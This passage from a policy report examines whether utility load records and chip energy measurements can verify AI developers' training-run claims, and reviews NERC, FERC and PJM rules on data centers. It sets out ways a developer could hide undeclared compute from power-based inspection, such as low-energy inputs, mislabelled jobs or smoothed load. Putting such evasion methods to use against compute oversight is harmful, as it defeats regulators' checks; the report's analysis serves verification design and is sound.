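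The effect also looks much too large to come from training alone. Coal plants emit roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the Oklahoma figures imply that the two plants together generated about 300 to 420 MW more than expected, day and night. Choi puts the Oklahoma cluster at 9,000 chips, which would draw 9 MW at a generous 1,000 W each. Training GLaM and PaLM can explain only a small part of the increase, and coal plants have other reasons to run more, such as a return from repairs or a rise in the price of gas.

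Choi suspects that Google also trained Gemini in Oklahoma but could not study it there in the thesis, because the site had been training one model after another since PaLM, which left no quiet period for comparison. A utility that relied on average demand to date a training run would have the same problem at any busy site.

In *Certificates without Electrons?*, Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026) covered more models and places. They linked each model to its developer's data centers, then compared areas near those sites with other areas around the time of the model's release. Their data included the hourly output of US fossil-fuel generators from 2021 to 2023, wholesale prices, and a monthly index of household power quality based on the Ting sensors. They say training dates and locations are mostly unknown, so they used release dates and treated the months just before a release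 as the training phase.

Compared with one month before a release, fossil-fuel generators within 20 miles of these data centers each produced an average of 6.3 MW more two months before it and 5.2 MW more two months after it. Household power quality near AI data centers worsened after releases by the equivalent of half an outage to one outage a year for an average customer.

The study also reports that wholesale prices rose by up to 25% in the worst-affected zone of PJM, but this number is hard to accept. Golden and colleagues calculate the price rise by dividing the percentage rise in demand by the supply elasticity, which measures how much generators increase output when prices rise. They list an elasticity of 31.64 for that zone, so a 25% price rise would require demand to grow by about 800%. Either the calculation has an error or the units don't match.

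The rise before release is weak evidence about training dates. In a study of this design, a difference that appears before the event is normally a sign that the two groups of areas were already diverging, but Golden and colleagues interpret it as the power used for training. Four of the five dates on their verified list are when developers opened access to a model. The only training date, for Meta's Code Llama, is accurate to the month. The list gives March 2023 for PaLM, a year after the end of Choi's training period, so a window of two months before that date would miss PaLM's training entirely.

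Their list of confirmed training locations also complicates Choi's account of Iowa, since it places GPT-4's training by OpenAI in West Des Moines. Choi discounts Microsoft's data centers there because most were still under construction in 2023, but a large AI cluster was evidently already running in the same utility's territory.

A fair test of dating would give analysts a site's load record without any dates for its jobs, ask them to mark where they think runs began and ended, and compare their marks with the developer's log. Golden and colleagues describe one step toward this, a search for unusual readings in the grid data, but they judge the search by whether those readings cluster around release dates, which they already knew.

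### From energy to operations

Suppose a site draws a steady 100 MW for 90 days and all of it goes to one training run:

100 MW × 24 hours × 90 days = 216,000 MWh, or 216 GWh

Assume that each chip accounts for 1,400 W, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. This is twice the H100's rated power. The site then has about 71,400 chips. Assume also that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, close to the H100's peak with the 16-bit numbers common in training. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so the most the site could do is

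71,400 × 10^15 × 7.78 × 10^6 = 5.6 × 10^26 operations

Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data and for each other. If utilization, the share of the peak that goes to useful arithmetic, was 30 to 50%, the run used about 1.7 to 2.8 × 10^26 operations. That is 17 to 28 times the EU's threshold of 10^25, which this site would pass in less than a week.

The estimate depends more on the hardware than on utilization. Meta's 150 MW data center has about 83,000 GB200 GPUs, or 1,800 W per GPU, and each GPU has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. With those chips, the same 216 GWh would give 3.2 × 10^26 to 5.4 × 10^26 operations. Using 8-bit numbers doubles a chip's peak rate, which could raise the total to about 10^27. The same energy use could therefore correspond to totals that differ by a factor of six, even if the whole site was used for one run. If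 part of the energy went to inference, failed experiments or filler work that smooths the load, the run's true total is lower.

It is also somewhat unclear which operations to count. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. This recalculation uses electricity, but a count based on the model's mathematics leaves it out.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a more careful version of this calculation, which multiplies the chips' measured power over time by their energy efficiency. Inspectors would estimate the efficiency from factors such as temperature, cooling, hardware wear and reference measurements. The paper warns that this is not straightforward. It suggests measuring only the AI chips so that other equipment does not complicate the estimate, but a utility's meter cannot separate the chips' power use from that of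 the other equipment.

Evidence from real workloads gives more reason for caution. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) criticizes earlier estimates of inference energy use for relying largely on theoretical efficiency, with little measurement of whole systems. In an experiment on image classifiers in *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026), energy use followed the number of operations among models of the same design, but hardly at all between different designs. An estimate calibrated on one kind of model may therefore be wrong for another, which is a problem if the inspector doesn't know what the developer is training.

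### How much work could stay hidden

Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation on an NVIDIA A100 ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold difference that came mostly from the number format. Within a single 16-bit format, it still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because of the values being multiplied. A developer could declare a job, run it with values that use little energy, and use the energy saved for undeclared work.

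The result is a share of the chip's declared capacity, which is the most it could compute in the period using the declared number format. In the worst case, the power readings cannot exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. Even this figure holds only if the inspector has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran in its declared format.

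The 1.16 figure is an upper limit, and perhaps no real schedule could reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues showed that hiding work is possible by building a working example, in which a run with hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity used the same total energy as a run without any.

Extra checks and assumptions greatly lower the ceiling. If inspectors re-run the declared work on their own chips to measure its energy, the ceiling falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.071 if they can assume that the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the language-model layers in the study, and to 0.059 if they also rule out idle states that a busy chip cannot be in. But re-running the work helps only if the inspectors know the clock speed of the developer's chips. No method for checking clock speed is ready for use, and without one the ceiling stays at about 1.

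Using 5.9% of the 100 MW site's capacity for 90 days would amount to 3.3 × 10^25 operations, still more than three times the EU threshold. This figure is only an illustration, because the measurements come from built-in energy counters on individual GPUs, and Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the limit to a whole facility. A meter outside the building would also register cooling and power-conversion losses, which would leave more room for hidden work.

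### Testing a developer's own figures

Load data is more useful when a developer has made a specific claim. Suppose a developer reports that a run took place at one site from March 1 to May 29 and drew an average of 100 MW. If hourly readings show the site at 20 MW until April, the report is wrong about the dates, the power or the place. An inspector can conclude this without knowing anything about cadences or chips. If the readings show 100 MW throughout, they are consistent with the report, but also with three months of heavy inference.

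The same data can show that a claimed amount of computation is impossible. Meta says its largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, on up to 16,000 H100s. With the assumptions above and a utilization of 40%, the run would last about 69 days, draw 22 MW and use 37 GWh. Even at the chips' peak rate, it would take more than 27 days. If a load record showed the cluster busy for only 20 days, the claimed operation count, number of chips or location would have to be wrong.

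This check is best at detecting exaggeration, but a developer trying to stay below a legal threshold would understate the total. Suppose the owner of the 100 MW site reports a single run of 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold. At 30% utilization, that run would need about 6.5 GWh, which leaves 209.5 GWh unexplained. The gap gives the inspector a reason to ask for a list of the other jobs, with their start times and chip counts. It does not prove that the report is false, because the remaining electricity may have gone to serving users.

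Such a list of jobs would be harder to falsify than a single total, because the jobs' power use would have to add up to the site's demand hour by hour. If the developer described most of the jobs as inference, it would also have to explain a steady half-hertz cycle in demand through all 90 days. A careful developer could still label a training job as something else that uses the same power, or underreport the job's operation count while reporting its energy use correctly.

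Confirming the total would require counting operations on the chips themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding to each chip a secure processor that records how much computation went into each intermediate result and passes the figure on in a verifiable receipt. Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the model's random starting point and add them up, as long as the system avoided counting the same work twice. Load data would still be useful at a site with such chips, because a large amount of energy use without matching receipts could point to chips working outside the system.

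## Who holds the load data and what the rules require

A load record can contradict a developer's account of a training run only if someone has kept the record and is allowed to share it. The company an inspector would want to check has the most detailed records, and those farther from the chips have less detailed ones.

### Who can see what

| Party | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Power readings from racks and batteries, plus job logs if it runs the chips itself | A tenant's job logs |
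| Local utility | Billing data, readings from nearby substations, the customer's description of the site | Anything behind the meter |
| Regional grid operator | Substation telemetry, zone totals, site models that utilities pass on | A separate fast reading for every site |
| Regulators | Replies to surveys, reviews of major incidents | Continuous readings |
| The public | Zone totals, incident summaries, home sensor data | Any single customer's load |

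A data center's owner may not know what the chips inside are doing. Many data centers rent space to other companies, and NERC warns in its May 2026 guideline on large loads that the owners of these buildings can find it harder to predict demand. NERC asks them to report the worst combined variability in all their tenants' demand. A utility can use that figure for planning but can't tell from it which tenant is training models.

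A regional grid operator such as PJM may not deal with a data center directly, because the customer that buys transmission service may be acting on the data center's behalf. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026) quotes a June 18 order about such customers from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards. FERC was concerned that PJM's tariff, which sets its terms of service, had no requirements for these customers on ride-through or on how fast a load may ramp up or down.

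Confidentiality rules further limit what regulators and the public learn. When utilities answer a NERC alert, Section 1500 of NERC's Rules of Procedure protects confidential information in their replies, and FERC receives an anonymized summary. Supply contracts and leases may also restrict disclosure. Published accounts of power swings give little detail about the sites and workloads involved.

### What NERC asks utilities to find out

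NERC set up a task force on large loads in 2024, according to *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation from the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy. In 2025, NERC published a first paper on the risks and sent utilities a Level 2 alert, which recommended practices and included a questionnaire. NERC (2026) concluded from the replies that utilities generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads, despite long experience with traditional loads, and that computational loads could grow exponentially within four years. In March 2026, NERC published a second paper, on gaps in existing standards.

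A stronger Level 3 alert followed on May 4, 2026. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks utilities and grid operators to take seven "essential actions":

1. Collect detailed data for modeling each site.
2. Study how computational loads could make the grid unstable.
3. Treat growth, new settings or a new use of a site as a change that may need fresh study.
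4. Test sites as they enter service.
5. Make sure routine faults do not cut off a site's grid supply, and work with owners to improve ride-through.
6. Install recorders that capture how a site behaves during disturbances.
7. Set up direct communication with the people who run each site.

Recipients had to report on their progress by August 3, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions. The alert did not go to data centers, which NERC did not yet register or regulate.

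Under the first action, planners should ask whether a site is for traditional computing and storage, AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, and may ask for percentages if the uses are mixed. An answer of "60% training" would help explain a steady half-hertz cycle in the site's load, but it would not show when a training run took place. Nobody checks the answer against the jobs the site runs.

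The alert also calls for the fastest expected change in demand, in megawatts per minute. That unit suits a factory starting up better than a training run, because a large training cluster can change its demand by tens of megawatts in a fraction of a second and then reverse the change. A planner who saw only the maximum rate would not know that the load was cycling.

NERC's guideline recommends more useful disclosures. Data centers would report any cyclical changes in demand and their frequencies, which for a training site means the rate of training iterations. They would also report expected demand over periods shorter than an hour, the share of load that comes from AI training, and any hardware or software that smooths oscillations. A developer that reported all of this would give its utility much of the information that a detector is meant to infer from the load. But the guideline is voluntary,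 and many of the answers are forecasts that a developer makes before the site opens. The forecast iteration rate may be out of date by the time the site trains its second model.

The guideline also includes a question about whether several data centers will work on the same training process. NERC's reason is a newly identified kind of load loss, in which a voltage dip at one site interrupts a shared job and demand falls at every other participating site, even where the voltage stayed normal. NERC says this is not well documented. If it happens, it could help an inspector, because a simultaneous drop in demand at distant sites with normal voltage would suggest that they were sharing a job.

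NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists "significant oscillations" that develop within seconds among the reasons for issuing the alert. Yet none of the alert's seven actions is specifically about oscillations, and the alert mentions them by name only in a footnote, which says that a site's model can include its behavior during power oscillations. The recorders in the sixth action are for studying disturbances, and a training cycle that causes no problems is not a disturbance. A utility could therefore follow all seven actions without ever looking for such a cycle.

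The testing action could incidentally help an inspector date the start of a training run. It calls for tests at full load and no load with the computing equipment installed and running, and for notice to the owners of any nearby power plants the tests might affect. Records of those tests would help the inspector distinguish a week of hardware checks from the start of a run.

### The federal order

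NERC had planned to turn some of this advice into binding standards by the end of 2026. On July 16, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) made that plan mandatory, because a voluntary timetable did not give FERC enough certainty. The order requires NERC to file its first standards by December 31, 2026, and FERC expects changes to the registration rules by the same date. A work plan for further standards is due by March 1, 2027.

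NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposes a new category of registered organization that would make data centers directly answerable to NERC. The August draft divides it into separate categories for the owner and the operator of a "computational load site".

In April, NERC proposed to register sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kilovolts or above, with at least 1 MW of computing. By August, it had raised the threshold to 50 MW at 100 kilovolts or above. Brinckman gives NERC's estimate that the higher threshold would cover 86% of the 79.5 GW of US data center load expected by the end of 2027. A 75 MW threshold would cover 80%.

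The remaining 14% is about 11 GW, and a site too small to register can still train a large model. With the H100 assumptions used earlier, a site just under 50 MW could perform roughly 0.8 to 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, 8 to 14 times the EU's threshold. Such a site could easily handle Meta's largest Llama 3 run. The 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart imagine for a covert run would draw only about 7 MW each. A 50 MW threshold is sensible for grid planning, but an AI inspector would probably want a lower one.

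### What the first standards would require

*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarizes the August drafts of the three standards. CLO-001 covers connection studies and modeling data, CLO-002 covers operating data and communication, and CLO-003 covers protection and recording equipment. The drafts' wording may have changed before the final ballot. The table compares the drafts with the Level 3 alert on the four points that matter most for recognizing a training run.

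| | Level 3 alert (voluntary) | August draft standards |
|---|---|---|
| Fast metering | Continuous recording at lower resolution, triggered recording at higher resolution | Fault recorders and dynamic disturbance recorders at the main transformer or grid connection |
| Workload type | Use of the site, possibly with percentages | Expected use or behavior of the computing equipment |
| Keeping records | Period left to each site | Data available on request, with no period given in Meier's summary |
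| Sharing beyond the utility | Grid planners, reliability coordinators, regional bodies and NERC | Other grid organizations that need the operating data |

Disclosure of expected use would become compulsory. Owners would have to update their modeling data at least every 13 months, but several training runs could start and finish between updates. A "qualified change" would require an earlier update, but each regional planner would decide what counts as one. The alert's example is converting a data warehouse or a cryptocurrency mine to AI training. Moving the same chips from inference to training might not count, even though it could turn a smooth load into a cycling one.

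Owners would also have to document that the settings in their models match the equipment in service. This checks only electrical settings, so an owner could pass it while giving a false description of the computing jobs.

Fault recorders would add little information about training runs. NERC's *PRC-002-3*, an older standard for transmission and generator owners, contains typical requirements for these devices. A recorder must save at least 16 samples per cycle of the alternating current, covering two cycles before the trigger, the first three after it and the last cycle of the fault. Those six cycles last a tenth of a second, much less than one training step. Abnormal current or low voltage triggers the recording, and training does not necessarily cause either.

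Dynamic disturbance recorders are more promising because they are the natural way to meet the alert's call for continuous recording at lower resolution. Even at this lower resolution, a recorder that stores readings at the rate of a PMU will capture every step of a typical run, unless smoothing has removed the signal. Its value to an inspector would then depend on how long the owner keeps the data.

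Storing the data need not cost much. At 30 power readings a second and 4 bytes each, a year of data takes up about 3.8 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the waveform data that an average substation in Dominion's pilot produced in a day. Even with separate voltage and current readings on all three conductors, a year of data from one site would fit on a cheap memory card.

Under the CLO-003 draft, whoever owns the main transformer would run the recorder. The owner may be the utility or the data center itself. If it is the data center, the company under inspection would keep the evidence, so the draft would not guarantee a meter outside the developer's control.

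The draft also requires records of when certain circuit breakers at the site open or close, including those for on-site generation. These records could help explain a sudden drop in load. If the generator breakers closed at that moment, the site probably switched to its own supply and the training may have continued.

### The ballot and the November filings

By mid-October, NERC's reliability standards for data centers and crypto loads had passed their final ballot and were going to NERC's board (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). The standards kept the threshold of 50 MW at 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

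NERC's filing presumably contains the standards that passed the ballot. The board had to approve them before they could go to FERC, according to Brinckman, who expected FERC to approve them in the first quarter of 2027. Neither filing binds data centers until FERC accepts it.

The first NERC standards set no minimum for ride-through. Owners would have to state the voltage at which their equipment disconnects, but they would not have to change it. NERC's drafting team had chosen to start with procedures it could adapt from existing standards and leave technical limits until later, though the omission looks strange after the loss of 3.8 GW in July. A standard on how sites must behave during disturbances is due to be drafted in 2027.

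NERC's working group is also preparing a proposal that would require data centers to report unexpected operations and investigate their causes. Depending on the final wording, this could produce written explanations for many of the sudden drops in load that are hard to interpret from load data alone. Meier says it is uncertain when work on such a standard will begin.

### Ride-through in Texas and PJM

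Texas moved first with NOGRR282, a rule that ERCOT developed with its market participants. The rule defines the voltage and frequency disturbances that large computational loads must ride through, according to *Large Load Risk* by Texas RE, the body that oversees reliability standards in the state. A draft paper from NERC's working group recommends the rule as a baseline for the rest of the continent. Meier adds that the group would adopt the Texas voltage requirements with modifications but set separate frequency requirements for each of the large grids. Separate frequency requirements make sense because the same loss of load pushes frequency much further in Texas than in the east.

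Texas also uses a different size threshold. ERCOT defines a large load as one of 75 MW or more, at any voltage, whether it is a data center or a steel mill. State law has used the same threshold since June 2025. NERC's standards would also apply in Texas, so a 60 MW data center there could be subject to the federal rules but fall below the state's threshold.

PJM filed its own ride-through proposal on November 16. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability as Data Center Demand* (2026) says the proposal would apply to computational loads of 50 MW or more from January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting. Existing sites would have a year from that date or from the start of commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM already serves about 10 GW of such load and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030. PJM says the requirements would have reduced the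 effects of the July event if the data centers had met them.

Ride-through rules concern how equipment behaves when the grid is disturbed, so they do little to reveal what the computers are doing. PJM's account of its filing mentions no duty to disclose workloads or keep load records. The rules could still make load records easier to interpret. If fewer sites disconnect during faults, the records will contain fewer long gaps that resemble the end of a run, and a larger share of the remaining drops will come from the site's own equipment or computing jobs.

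The ramp-rate limits that PJM plans to develop next could have the opposite effect. A limit on changes over several minutes would make the load rise and fall more gradually at the start and end of a run but leave the step cycle alone. A limit on changes within each second would push developers toward batteries or filler work, which would shrink the cycle. Within a few years, grid rules could therefore require better recorders at data centers while removing much of what an AI inspector would want them to record.

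### Should more people see the data?

Grid engineers have their own reasons to want more disclosure. If Dominion's operators had known the data center's usual workload, they might not have suspected an unstable grid. The owner of a nearby power plant could use the same information to check for fatigue in the plant's turbine shafts. Researchers would benefit too, since neither Choi nor Golden and colleagues had load data from a data center.

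A utility's hourly readings are useful for AI oversight because they are one of the few existing independent checks on a developer's figures, and nobody has to enter the data center to use them.

Developers can reply that the timing of a run is a trade secret. A rival with an hourly load record might see when a large job began, how long it lasted and whether it kept failing. This is a fair objection to publishing the data live, but a weaker one to releasing it a year later, when the model may already be on sale. The size of a site is often already public. Meta has published the chip count and power of one large cluster, and Tesla has done the same for Colossus.

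Another commercial worry is that someone could reconstruct a model from its power draw, as in the attacks that Gargiulo and Kulp cite. The danger is probably small with utility data, because little fine detail reaches the grid connection.

The security objection is stronger for some data than for others. A list of the voltages at which each data center disconnects would help an attacker choose the line whose failure would drop the most load. Someone who controlled a data center's computers could use a record of the grid's natural frequencies to cycle the load at the rate most harmful to the grid. NERC already promises in its alert to protect critical energy infrastructure information, and protection settings such as these voltages seem an obvious candidate. One site's hourly demand last spring seems much less useful to an attacker.

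Wider access could also make the data worse. Utilities depend on what data centers tell them, and a developer that expected its answers to reach an AI regulator might describe its workloads more vaguely. Grid planners would lose information they need, and the regulator would gain little.

A narrower arrangement would avoid some of these problems. The utility could keep the recorder data for a year or two and release nothing by default. If a regulator had a developer's declared dates and power use, the utility could compare them with its record and report only whether they matched. FERC's July order is about grid reliability, and the August drafts direct data to organizations that run or plan the grid, so a regulator would probably need separate legal authority even for this comparison. A developer that wanted to support its own figures could ask its utility to make the comparison.
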